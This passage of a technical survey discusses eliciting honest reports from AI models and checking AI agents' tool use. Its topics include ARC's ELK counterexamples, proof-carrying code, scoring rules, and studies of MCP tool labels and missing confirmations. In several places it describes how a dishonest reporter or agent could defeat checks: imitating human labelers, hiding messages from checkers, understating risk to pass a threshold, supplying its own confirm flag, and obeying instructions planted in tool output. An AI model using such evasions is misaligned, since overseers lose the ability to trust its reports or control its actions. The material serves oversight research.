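The training data can include only the first two rows, because nobody can label the last one correctly. Both reporters answer those two rows perfectly, so training does not favor the honest one, and adding more examples of the same kind does not help. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the honest reporter because it reproduces those mistakes.

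Christiano and colleagues consider three ways of getting better data, and find a possible failure in each:

- A trusted person could tamper with the vault in secret and then label what happened, so that a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer gives wrong answers. But a reporter could imitate a more careful observer, who checks for every trick that a person might think of. It would still miss tricks that rely on facts no person knows.
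- AI assistants could teach people more about the world. But training a network to predict may uncover some facts far more cheaply than any process that also explains them to people. The reporter could then imitate the best-informed person the budget allows, and that person would still have gaps.
- People could adopt the most accurate predictive model available and label the data with its help. But that model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and then people cannot use it to answer the question.

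The alternative is to change the training so that it favors the direct translator even when both reporters give the same answers. The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for such ideas in early 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but still had a counterexample to each main family of proposals.

| Proposal | How a dishonest reporter could still succeed |
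|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, even when the video is the same | It uses the internal state as a source of random numbers and picks any story that fits the video |
| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | It hides messages to the second AI in details that nobody can check |
| Penalize answers that jump when the world changes only slightly | The predictor may store the world as sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny change, so the honest reporter jumps too |
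| Penalize reliance on many parts of the predictor | Working out what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer parts than working out what is true |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | The predictor starts to use a fundamentally different method, and the reporter learns to imitate people for that method only |
| Train on increasingly careful human judges and extrapolate | It imitates a judge slightly better than any in the training data, who still misses some tampering |

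A counterexample in this exercise is a plausible situation in which the method would fail. ARC does not have to show that the situation is likely, because it wants methods that keep working however capable the models become. Someone checking a database agent this year could reasonably use a method that ARC has rejected, if it works on the models involved.

Later experiments suggest that some methods work on some models. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers could still usually recover the right answer from the models' internal activations. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to expose the secret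 was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. Reading the model's internals also helped, but less.

In both experiments the researchers planted the error or the secret themselves, so they could tell when a method succeeded. In the case described in the last row of the database table, nobody has the right answer to compare with. The results are evidence that information a model withholds is often accessible, but they do not rule out a reporter that has learned to imitate its checkers.

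Newer proposals mostly combine or extend these ideas. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report on the model's internal states. *MechELK* (2026) locates internal features that seem to carry a piece of knowledge and tests whether they cause the model's answers. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), the developer trains the model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good each evaluator is. After training, the developer asks for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve.

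ARC had considered a similar idea among the prize entries. It objected that the model may simply learn how the training judgments were produced, and may then give bad answers for any level of evaluator quality absent from the training, such as that of an ideal evaluator. The method may still work on current models, but good results with ordinary evaluators would not show that it works for an ideal one.

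### Evidence that the recipient can check

The recipient can demand evidence that would expose a lie, rather than try to make the agent honest. Computer scientists developed two versions of this approach for programs from untrusted sources.

In *proof-carrying code*, the host publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may write only to its own part of memory. The producer sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The host then uses the program it received to derive a logical formula that is true only if the program is safe, and checks that the proof establishes this formula. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied the method to the kernel, the core of an operating system, and *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) extended it to other settings.

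The host doesn't need to know or trust the producer. If someone alters the program on the way, the host derives a different formula, and the old proof will normally fail. If the proof still works, the altered program is safe too. The producer does the hard work of finding the proof, and the host can check it quickly. The safety checks also add nothing to the program's running time. Necula used the method for network packet filters, small programs that decide which incoming data to accept, and they ran faster than similar filters built with other techniques.

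The other version is *model-carrying code*, in which the producer sends a short description of the program's security-relevant behavior instead of a proof (Sekar, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2003, *Model-Carrying Code*). The description covers the program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or send data (Roitzsch, 2008, *Model-Carrying Code*, slides). The recipient's policy describes forbidden sequences of calls, and an automatic checker determines whether the description allows any of them.

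The description might be false, so the recipient also monitors the program as it runs. Let M be the behavior the description allows, P the behavior the policy permits, and A the program's actual behavior. The recipient checks M ⊆ P before the run, and the monitor enforces A ⊆ M during it, so A ⊆ M ⊆ P for the behavior the monitor can observe. A producer gains nothing by leaving an action out of the description, because the monitor stops the program when it attempts that action. However, the monitor may stop the program halfway through a task, leaving some of the work to undo.

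| | What the producer sends | What the recipient checks | What the recipient must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain declaration | A list of effects | Nothing | The producer |
| Proof-carrying code | Program and formal proof | That the proof fits this program and this policy | The proof checker, the program that derives the formula, and the policy |
| Model-carrying code | Program and description of its behavior | That the description meets the policy, and that the program keeps to the description | The automatic check, the monitor and the policy |

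A bug in the program that derives the formula would be serious, because the host would then accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Model-carrying code is easier to apply to existing software. Sekar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues say in an earlier paper, *Model-Carrying Code (MCC)* (2001), that it works for programs in C and C++, whereas proof-carrying code was then limited to safer languages.

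Either method could let a host check a provider's claims about a local tool. For example, a policy could require a program to copy a file before overwriting it. Neither method would have saved the invoices, because the database's own rule, not the program, removes them. A provider could extend the proof to cover such rules, but only if the host had an accurate copy of them.

### Scoring forecasts when blocked actions have no outcome

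Even an honest agent with complete access can only give a probability for some effects. A host can rarely prove a single forecast wrong, but it can score many forecasts against what happened. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) defines a *proper* scoring rule as one under which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the true distribution. One such rule is the Brier score, which for a reported probability *r* is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

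Suppose an action has a true 20% chance of causing an irreversible loss. The expected score is

0.2 × (1 − r)² + 0.8 × r² = 0.16 + (r − 0.2)²

so an honest report of 20% has an expected score of 0.16. A report of 5% has an expected score of 0.1825, and the agent loses by understating the risk.

Suppose the company blocks every action with a reported risk above 10%. The honest report leads to a block, so nobody scores it. If the agent also gains something from getting tasks done, it can report exactly 10%, and the action runs at an expected score of 0.17. An agent that cares only about its score has a reason to overstate the risk instead. For an action with a true risk of 1%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.0099. An exaggerated warning of 30% adds nothing to the agent's score, because the action is blocked and nobody finds out that the warning was exaggerated.

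Even with a perfectly honest agent, the company collects no outcomes for forecasts above 10%, and so cannot learn whether the agent's "20%" means 20%. (The incentives matter only if something depends on the scores, such as the agent's training or its permissions.)

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem with human experts. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that an ordinary proper scoring rule does not produce truthful reports when the decision maker sees only the chosen action's outcome. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules meant to keep experts truthful when they care which decision their forecast leads to.

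One remedy is to run a random sample of the blocked actions anyway, on a copy of the system where possible. Suppose a report would score S if its action ran. If the company runs each blocked action with probability ε and divides the resulting score by ε, the expected score is ε × (S/ε) = S. Honest reports then have the best expected score again, on both sides of the 10% line. The company must choose the sample at random after the agent has reported, or the agent could be honest only about the sampled actions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that with several competing forecasters, the decision maker can exclude some actions from the sampling and still reward honesty about the rest. That would help with actions too dangerous to try.

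Suppose the company blocks 1,000 actions that each have a 20% chance of irreversible loss, and runs a sample of 2% of them for real. It should expect about 4 losses in the 20 runs, and even then it would have only a rough estimate of the risk, since 2 losses or 6 would be unsurprising. Rare losses need much larger samples. To be 95% confident that a risk is below 1%, the company needs about 300 runs without a single loss. Running the sample on a copy of the database avoids the damage, but the company can't learn how customers would respond to emails that are never sent to them.

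Sampling also does not remove the agent's interest in getting actions approved. Let *b* be the value to the agent of having the action run, and suppose the company multiplies all scores by a factor *k*. If the true risk *q* is above 10%, understating it as 10% lowers the agent's expected score by k(q − 0.1)² but gains it *b*. The agent therefore benefits from understating the risk whenever q is less than 0.1 + √(b/k). With b = 1 and k = 100, that is any risk between 10% and 20%. The company can narrow this range with a larger *k* but cannot eliminate it.

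### Bounding the risk when the right theory is unknown

A checker can also avoid risky trials and reason cautiously from the data it already has. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask when such a checker can guarantee that its estimate of the risk is not too low. They compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote might overrule that member. Using the highest risk that any member predicts would never give too low an estimate, but one member with a far-fetched theory could then block every action. They therefore consider only members whose theories remain plausible given the data.

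The checker starts with a list of theories and a prior probability for each, which it updates by Bayes' rule to get posterior probabilities. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays in the plausible set if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α < δ × P(i*), where P(i*) is the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of harm from any action never exceeds the highest risk predicted for it by any theory in the plausible set.

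For example, suppose three theories about the database have posterior probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and predict that the deletion will cause irreversible loss with probability 1%, 8% and 60%, respectively.

| α | Plausible theories | Upper estimate of the risk | Decision if the limit is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | The two most probable | 8% | Allow |
| 0.04 | All three | 60% | Block |

The guarantee usually requires a very small α. If the true theory's prior probability, P(i*), were 1% and the company wanted 95% confidence, α would have to be below 0.0005. Theories with a tiny posterior probability would then count, and a single pessimistic one could block the action. The company also doesn't know P(i*), since it doesn't know which theory is true.

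Bengio and colleagues prove another bound for data that are independent samples from one fixed distribution. In that case the checker can use the single theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The bound holds once there are enough samples, but the theorem does not give the number. An agent's actions usually change what it sees next, so its data are rarely independent samples.

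Both results assume that the true theory is on the list and that the checker can compute the posterior probabilities exactly. They also assume that the theories yield a probability of harm, which requires a source of information about what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues leave building that source to future work. They also list as open problems how to limit overcaution, how to do the computation efficiently, and how to keep an agent from finding loopholes in a learned risk estimator.

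The test of the bounds used a small simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among 10 options with unknown average rewards, and the game "explodes" if a reward is too high. There are 1,024 possible theories with equal prior probability, so 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 games per setting, checkers with α near 0 rejected almost every action and prevented most explosions, but the agent earned very little reward. With α near 1, they rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Values in between did roughly as well as averaging the risk over all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The game has a complete list of theories and exact probabilities, and a company could have neither for its database.

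The bound also depends on accurate records of harm. If one theory predicts when harm happens, another predicts when someone records harm, and they agree on everything else, no data can separate them while the records are accurate. The first wrong record will favor the theory about records, just as mistaken labels favor the human simulator over the direct translator. With a small enough α, the true theory very probably stays in the plausible set until then. If that theory counts tampering with the records as a harm, the checker can block the first attempt to tamper.

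## Labels attached to tools, compared with the code

A Model Context Protocol server can label its tools, for example to tell hosts that a tool only reads data. Each label is a claim about every call of the tool, and the server's author usually writes it long before an agent considers a particular call. In 2026, researchers examined how often servers use these labels, whether tools' descriptions match their code, and whether anyone has to approve a destructive call before it runs.

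### The four hints and their defaults

The Model Context Protocol has had tool labels, called annotations, since March 2025. There are four besides a display title, and the protocol's maintainers describe each of the four as a hint.

| Hint | Question | Default | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation if the answer is yes |
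| `destructiveHint` | If the tool changes something, might it destroy as well as add? | Yes | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same inputs? | No | Retry after a failure if the answer is yes |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside parties or systems? | Yes | Treat the tool's output as possibly hostile |

If `delete_accounts` has no hints, a host should assume by default that the tool changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. Hosts must distrust hints, like tool descriptions, unless they come from a trusted server.

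"Destructive" in this vocabulary means the opposite of "additive", so the label doesn't show whether a change can be undone. A tool that emails 412 customers only adds messages, so its author could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false, even though the emails can't be unsent. Deleting a record counts as destructive even when the record can be restored.

### What an untrusted hint is worth

The protocol's designers disagreed about the hints from the start. During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wrote that the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but he wondered what a host could do with a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore everything an untrusted server attaches to a tool, even the display title. As a compromise, the designers kept the labels, called them all hints, and let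 each host decide how much weight to give them.

In March 2026, the maintainers also argued that the hints do not need to be perfectly reliable if a host feeds them into a policy engine that checks other signals too. A policy engine is a program that applies rules such as "no destructive tools without approval".

This defense works better for hints that warn than for hints that reassure. A host can safely act on a warning from an unknown server, since a false warning only causes an unnecessary prompt. A claim that a tool is read-only is useful only if it lets the host skip a precaution, and a dishonest server would make the claim to get that precaution skipped. The maintainers agree that `readOnlyHint` is unusable from an untrusted server. Hosmer's argument is therefore stronger for reassuring hints than for warnings. A policy engine that skips a confirmation needs other evidence that skipping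 is safe, and if that evidence is a sandbox that prevents the tool from writing anything, the hint adds very little. The maintainers recommend sandboxes and network controls wherever someone needs a guarantee.

They also point out that the risk of a tool depends on the other tools in the session. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of three abilities the "lethal trifecta": reading private data, taking in untrusted content, and communicating with the outside. An agent that has all three may follow instructions hidden in a calendar invitation and send the user's email to a stranger. A label on an email search tool alone can't express this risk, because the same tool can be harmless in one session and dangerous in another.

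Hosts made little use of the hints in early 2026. According to the maintainers, no host let users filter tools by hint or showed the hints in its approval prompts. The nearest equivalent in regular use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open at that time. Two were drafts. GitHub and OpenAI had written one together, on trust and sensitivity, and the other was a broad proposal on governance and user experience. The remaining three, `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`, were listed only as proposals. None of the five titles mentions reversibility. The existing hints don't cover it either. Trofimov and Novikov reviewed those hints and found nothing about compensating for an effect, learning the outcome of an unconfirmed call, or holding an effect back.

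An interest group now reviews these proposals together. Its charter, published by the Model Context Protocol project, counts six proposals and limits the group to recommendations, because changes to the protocol go through a separate process. One of the charter's open questions is whether to allow hints that change from one call to the next. A useful hint about reversibility would probably have to change this way, because reversibility depends on the state of the system.

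### A census of what servers declare

Trofimov and Novikov measured how servers fill in the four hints. On July 27, 2026, they copied the protocol's official registry, which listed 18,688 distinct servers. They excluded 9,454 that had no internet address, because querying them would have required running unknown software. They requested a list of tools from each of the remaining 9,234, and 4,838 returned at least one tool. Most failed requests were connection errors. The servers that responded with tools listed 98,291 in total, with a median of 11 per server.

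At least one hint appears on 74.0% of the tools, but that share falls to 52.8% without one large publisher. That publisher runs 1,274 of the servers, supplies 44,227 of the tools (45.0%), and sets all four hints on every tool. The most common pattern in the whole census (read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat, open-world) covers 39.9% of tools. Without the large publisher, it covers 7.3%, and the most common pattern is no hints, at 47.2%.

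The most important hint for approval is `destructiveHint`, which 65.8% of tools carry. It applies only to tools that can change something, and servers also label most of the tools that carry it read-only. Only 12.9% of all tools have a `destructiveHint` that applies, and in 3.1%, or about 3,000 tools, the server declares the operation destructive. Without the large publisher, these last two figures barely change, to 11.7% and 3.2%.

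About 9.8% of tools therefore change something and are explicitly labeled "not destructive". Where the hint applies, servers label tools "not destructive" about three times as often as "destructive". These labels may be accurate, since many tools only add things, but the census covers only declarations, so it can't be used to check.

### Descriptions compared with code

A language model chooses tools mainly by reading about them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the text a model can read about a tool, which consists of its name, its input format and its description, with the tool's code. They did not examine the four hints. They write Φ for a tool's function and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, and call a tool inconsistent if

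Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

where "claim" refers to the description and "act" to the code. The condition on Ψ is the one for undeclared effects, A ⊈ D, except that Ψ_act comes from reading the code, not from running it.

Shi and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of inconsistency, which they illustrate with a file-search tool.

| Kind | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Searches cloud storage as well |
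| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the file with that name |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches for files by name |
| Undeclared resource use | "Search local files by name" | Builds an index of the whole disk first |
| Undeclared change of state | "Search local files by name" | Gives every user full access to the folder |
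| Undeclared data flow | "Search local files by name" | Sends the search term to a remote server |

The program DCIChecker finds the function that runs when an agent calls a tool, then follows that function's calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It also picks out sensitive operations such as network requests. It then gives the collected code and the tool's description to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

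The model tends to judge a description and its code consistent when asked whether they are consistent, and inconsistent when asked whether they are inconsistent. DCIChecker therefore uses both prompts and requires each answer to name the kind of inconsistency, if any. If the two answers agree completely, DCIChecker accepts them. Otherwise, it gives the model both sets of reasons in a third prompt and has it decide.

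Shi and colleagues tested this on 400 real tools that they had labeled by hand.

| Prompts | Flagged tools that really are inconsistent | Inconsistent tools that the program flags |
|---|---|---|
| "Consistent?" only | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| "Inconsistent?" only | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

With both prompts and arbitration, the program was right about 96.75% of the tools. The arbitration step decided 153 of the 400 cases, so the two prompts often gave different answers.

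The 97.5% in the table is probably too high for the full collection of tools. The researchers drew half of their sample from tools the program had flagged and half from tools it had passed. They found 8 false alarms among the flagged tools and 5 missed inconsistencies among the passed ones. In the full collection, the program passed about eight tools for every one it flagged, so misses lower the percentage caught much more than they do in the sample. If the same error rates apply, the program missed roughly 380 inconsistent tools and caught about 83% of them. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 5 misses.

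The collection contained 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. The program flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the total and 11.2% of the 17,030 that had a usable description to compare with the code. Correcting for the estimated errors would raise the 11.2% to about 13%. About a third of the servers had at least one inconsistent tool, but 183 servers with three or more accounted for 60% of the cases. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers repeat the same habits and templates across their tools.

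Overclaimed functions were the largest group, at 35.4% of cases. They waste an agent's time, but they don't surprise an approver with extra changes. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of cases, or about 470 tools. That number leaves out some tools that do more than their descriptions disclose, because the researchers assigned each tool one main category. A "search" tool that deletes files, for example, counts as a misclaimed function.

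Some of the real cases would mislead a person who approves actions. According to its description, one tool requires the user to approve each order before it goes to a financial exchange, but the code submits orders without approval. Another tool is described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploads them to an outside service. Shi and colleagues do not assume bad intent. A tool's author may have changed the code and forgotten to update the description, or described a feature and never built it.

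### Who asks before a destructive call runs

A false promise of approval does less harm if another program asks the user anyway. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (November 2026), Yao, Yang and colleagues read source code to find out whether one does. The host can show a prompt before it forwards a call. The server can also send the host a question to relay to the user (called *elicitation* in the protocol), but only some hosts relay these questions. The specification doesn't define what a server should do when a host doesn't relay them.

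Servers and hosts each have reason to rely on the other to ask for confirmation. A server for the mapping program QGIS has its confirmation turned off by default because its developers expected hosts to ask. A server has no way to check whether the host has asked.

Yao and colleagues took 1,000 software repositories from the official registry, the 200 with the most stars and 800 chosen at random. They counted a tool as destructive if a call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A rule-based program searched the code for tools that looked destructive, and two language models from different companies then classified a sample of 366. A third model classified the tools on which the first two differed. This left 269 destructive tools.

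The rule-based program misses most destructive tools. The researchers listed all 1,519 tools in 40 of the repositories and found that 319 were destructive. The program had flagged only 54 of those 319. The estimates in the next table include the tools it missed.

| What happens on the server before a destructive tool runs | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| No confirmation, and no destructive label | 70% |
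| No confirmation, but a destructive label | 20% |
| A confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| A question to the user, but the tool runs anyway if the host cannot relay it | 0.2% |
| A refusal unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

The first two rows together cover the 90% of destructive tools that have no confirmation on the server (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The split between the two rows is much less certain (the interval for the first row is 43% to 88%) because it depends heavily on a few of the 40 repositories. The 319 destructive tools make up 21% of the tools in those repositories, while servers in the census declared only 3.1% of tools destructive. The samples and definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but a gap this large suggests that most destructive tools carry no warning.

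The third row covers tools that refuse the first call and return an instruction to repeat it with `confirm=true`, which the model can add without involving a person. The researchers also read all 36 repositories that mention elicitation and found 168 tools that ask the user before a destructive action by default. If the host cannot relay the question, 30 of these tools go ahead (*fail open*), 100 fall back on a confirmation that the model can supply, and 38 refuse (*fail closed*).

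Two people checked the models' work on 60 tools. They agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58. They disagreed with the models on whether a tool was destructive in 5 of the 56 cases where they were sure. Each time, the models had counted a reversible or harmless action, such as renaming a project, as destructive. Correcting for this would remove about 12% of the tools from the destructive group.

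Yao and colleagues examined the other side of the connection in 41 open-source hosts: 25 applications, such as coding assistants and chat programs, and 16 toolkits for building agents. An AI coding agent traced what each host does with an ordinary tool call under default settings. A second agent independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each.

Of the 41 hosts, seven prompt the user for approval before ordinary calls. One uses the tool's hints to determine whether to prompt, one uses a language model, and 32 have no approval step by default, including 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 toolkits. In 39 of the hosts, a destructive label made no difference to whether the host prompted the user. The designers' dispute over untrusted hints has had little practical effect so far, because most hosts ignore warnings from trusted servers too.

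The researchers then paired every sampled destructive tool with every host. The call would run without enforced human approval in 60.7% of the pairs with the 25 applications, and in 74.9% of the pairs with all 41 hosts. Because servers rarely ask for approval, both figures mostly reflect which hosts are on the list. When the researchers added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, and relied on their documentation, the figure for applications fell to 47.5%. In trial runs, instructions planted in a tool's output also led several inexpensive models to delete things the user had not asked them to delete.

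### What would change if hosts acted on the labels

Yao and colleagues calculated what three changes would do to these figures. The table gives their results for the 25 applications.

| Scenario | Destructive tools that run without enforced approval | Destructive tools that the server refuses to run | Harmless tools for which someone asks the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults as they are | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
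| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless the tool has a label of read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person has answered | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying servers' questions to the user helps little because few servers send any. Asking the user for approval unless a tool's label indicates that it is safe would help a great deal. The protocol treats a tool with no hints as destructive by default, so applying this rule would trigger a prompt for all the unlabeled tools that now run without approval, and there are many of them.

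The remaining 5.4% of the destructive tools that the rule-based program flagged carry a reassuring label, and their servers do not ask for confirmation. Nothing would trigger a prompt in a host that relies on the label. The hosts' defaults don't matter in this scenario, so the percentage is the same for all 41 hosts. Including the tools that the program missed raises it to at least 10.6%.

Some of these labels may be correct by the protocol's definition. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, but a tool's author may consider it merely additive and label it that way. The user gets no prompt, whether or not the label is correct. Hosts could catch such tools by skipping the prompt only for tools labeled read-only, but users would then get even more prompts.

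The results could be worse than 5.4% in practice. The calculation assumes honest servers, but under the protocol's rules a host should not believe a reassuring label from a server it does not trust. Labels also have little influence on hosts today, so tool authors gain little by getting them wrong. If a "non-destructive" label spared users a prompt, authors who wanted their tools to run without interruption would have a reason to apply it too readily.

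The drawback of the change is that hosts would ask about far more harmless actions. The 82.6% covers only tools that the rule-based program had flagged and that turned out to be harmless. Users would also see prompts for ordinary, unlabeled reading tools. There could be many of these prompts, because so many tools in the census have no hints, and they would add to users' consent fatigue.

If every server refused, there would be no unapproved calls, but most destructive tools would be unusable. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the user would approve the call in the host and the server would still refuse it, because it could not detect the approval. Yao and colleagues suggest that the protocol let a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that servers refuse only when nobody has asked the user. Servers would then have to trust the host's declaration.

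### Declaring intent before each step

Another approach has the agent make a new statement before every action. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) sets out a format for these statements. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

Under the draft, the agent cannot act directly. It sends each request to a separate enforcement component, together with a record that includes:

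- the name of the action
- the goal it serves
- the basis for choosing it, such as an instruction, a fixed rule or the agent's own inference
- the agent's confidence that the action is appropriate, from 0 to 1
- whether a person should decide

The component checks the record's format, signs it and writes it to a log. It then applies the operator's rules and allows or denies the action. If the agent has asked for a human decision, the action waits for one even if the rules permit it. After an action runs, the component compares the action's name with the name in the record.

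This procedure prevents an agent from inventing a reason after something has gone wrong. It does not show that the original reason was true, and Sato acknowledges that a compromised agent can submit a false one. The comparison afterwards only checks whether the two names are the same string. If the agent requests `delete_accounts` and the component runs `delete_accounts`, the result is a match, whatever happens to the 9,000 invoices. The record has no required field for a list of effects or for reversibility, so the log would contain nothing to compare with the damage.

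The draft handles confidence similarly. The component warns when an agent often reports high confidence for actions that the rules then deny or refer to a person. By default, it warns when these denials and referrals exceed 40% of the number of high-confidence reports within a window of at least 10 records. This tests whether the agent can predict the operator's rules. An agent that is confident about permitted actions that turn out badly would not trigger the warning.

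Sato described the May 24, 2026 version of the text as automatically bringing in a person when the executed action didn't match the declared one. The June 30 version requires a warning alert instead, and expires on December 30, 2026, unless another version replaces it. Sato intends the document to become a standard, but it has no official standing. Its file name has Sato's name where a working group's would normally be, which by IETF convention marks an individual submission.

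### What the code leaves open

Reading code is a good way to show that a safeguard is missing. If no path from the tool call to the deletion includes a question to the user, the deletion will happen without one, even if the server's description is reassuring. Reading the code can also reveal effects that an author forgot or concealed, such as the upload in the PDF converter, and it lets a researcher examine a destructive tool without running it.

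Unlike a conservative checker, the methods in these studies do not guarantee that they will catch every effect. A language model that reads code can raise false alarms and miss problems, as the hand-labeled sample shows. DCIChecker follows function calls only three levels deep and only within the project, so it would miss the database rule that deletes the invoices.

The code a researcher reads may also differ from the code that runs. Yao and colleagues tested seven of their hosts with a harmless server of their own, and the results matched their reading of the source with one exception. The source of the coding assistant opencode supported elicitation, but the release they ran did not yet include it. Such a difference is harder to detect on a remote server, because the user cannot see which version the operator has installed, and the operator can replace it at any time.

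Settings also affect whether a prompt appears. An operator may turn on a confirmation that is off by default, and a user may click "always allow" and never see another prompt. Yao and colleagues describe only default behavior, and they record whether a prompt appears, not whether anyone reads it.

Finally, none of these studies measured how often people use the tools. Each pair of a tool and a host counts equally, whether nobody has ever connected the two or thousands of companies do so every day. The 60.7% therefore does not measure the share of real deletions that run without approval, nor does the 9.93% measure how often an agent relies on a wrong description. Measuring either would require records of actual calls.

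## Experiments on predicting effects with fixed rules and with models

A label such as `destructiveHint` has to describe every call of a tool. A prediction for a single call can use that call's inputs and the current state of the system, so it can be different for deleting 412 customer accounts than for deleting one test record. Researchers have tested both fixed rules and language models as predictors. Rules give the same answer every time but cover only the cases that the people who wrote them thought of. Models can assess cases that no rule covers, though their mistakes are harder to foresee.

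### Silent failures in commands and edits

If an agent misspells the name of a program, the computer reports an error and the agent can try again. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, calls this a *clean failure*. But if someone adds a line at the top of a file before the agent tells an editing tool to replace lines 40 to 52, the tool overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. This is a *silent failure*, in which the action has an unintended effect and no error message appears.

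Silent failures are hard to count afterward because nothing marks them. Althoubi therefore specified the correct effect of each test action before running any tests. Any action that had a different effect counted as a silent failure, and nobody had to guess what the agent had meant.

One of the two experiments used 9,930 shell commands for 482 programs. Althoubi took 1,986 valid commands from a public collection and altered commands to produce four groups of 1,986 invalid ones. One group named programs that don't exist, one broke the shell's grammar, and the other two used long and short options, respectively, that the program doesn't have. The verifier checks each command without running it. It passes the text to the shell's own parser, checks whether the program is installed, and compares the options with those in the program's help text.

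| Checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 25.5% | 0% |
| Syntax and program | 50.0% | 0% |
| Syntax, program and options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but without judging options that have one dash and several letters | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All 198 rejected valid commands used a real option that the verifier had failed to find in the help text.

The first two rows are less impressive than they look. Althoubi describes the tests that established which commands were invalid as independent of the verifier, but the verifier runs the same tests for syntax and missing programs. It was therefore almost certain to recognize those commands, and it catches half of all errors because those commands make up half of the invalid ones. The improvement in the last row has no downside only because none of the artificial errors involved an option of that form.

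Many of these commands would have failed cleanly even without a verifier, since a shell cannot run a program that doesn't exist. Checking in advance matters more when one line contains several commands. In `make_backup; delete_accounts`, if the backup program is missing, the shell reports an error and still runs `delete_accounts`.

The other experiment measures silent failure more directly. Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files, wrote each one in several formats, and changed the files' indentation or line positions before applying the edits.

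| How the edit identifies its place | Correct after the file changed | Silent failure after the file changed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact old text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Old text, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Old text, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Diff (the change plus the lines around it) | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

When the text moved by a single line, edits that used line numbers corrupted almost every file. Edits that identified a function by name replaced the wrong one in 12.7% of cases even when the file had not changed, because some files contain several functions with the same name.

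Requiring an edit to include the text it replaces makes the edit safer because the tool can reject it if that text is missing. The tool also has to reject the edit if the text appears more than once. When Althoubi let the tool use the first match, the silent failure rate with exact matching rose from 0% to 2.0%. Approximate matching was much riskier when an edit changed two places at once, with 39% of attempts failing silently. A stricter tool, which accepted an approximate match only if it was close and clearly better than the next best, failed silently once in 8,320 trials. But it correctly applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching.

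This is a good trade where a refusal costs one more attempt and a corrupted file might go unnoticed for weeks.

These rules don't depend on the agent's word, and they use no second model that could repeat the agent's mistake. However, they rely on the help text, which is itself the program author's claim. Althoubi also assumes that the agent is careless rather than hostile and that the software carries out the action as written. The verifier checks only whether a command or edit can run as written, not whether anyone wants the result, so it would pass a valid command to delete the wrong 412 accounts.

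The errors were artificial too. Althoubi tested only 42 commands and 9 edits from a real model, and all were valid, so we cannot tell from the experiments how often agents make the mistakes these rules catch.

### Rules that cover several calls

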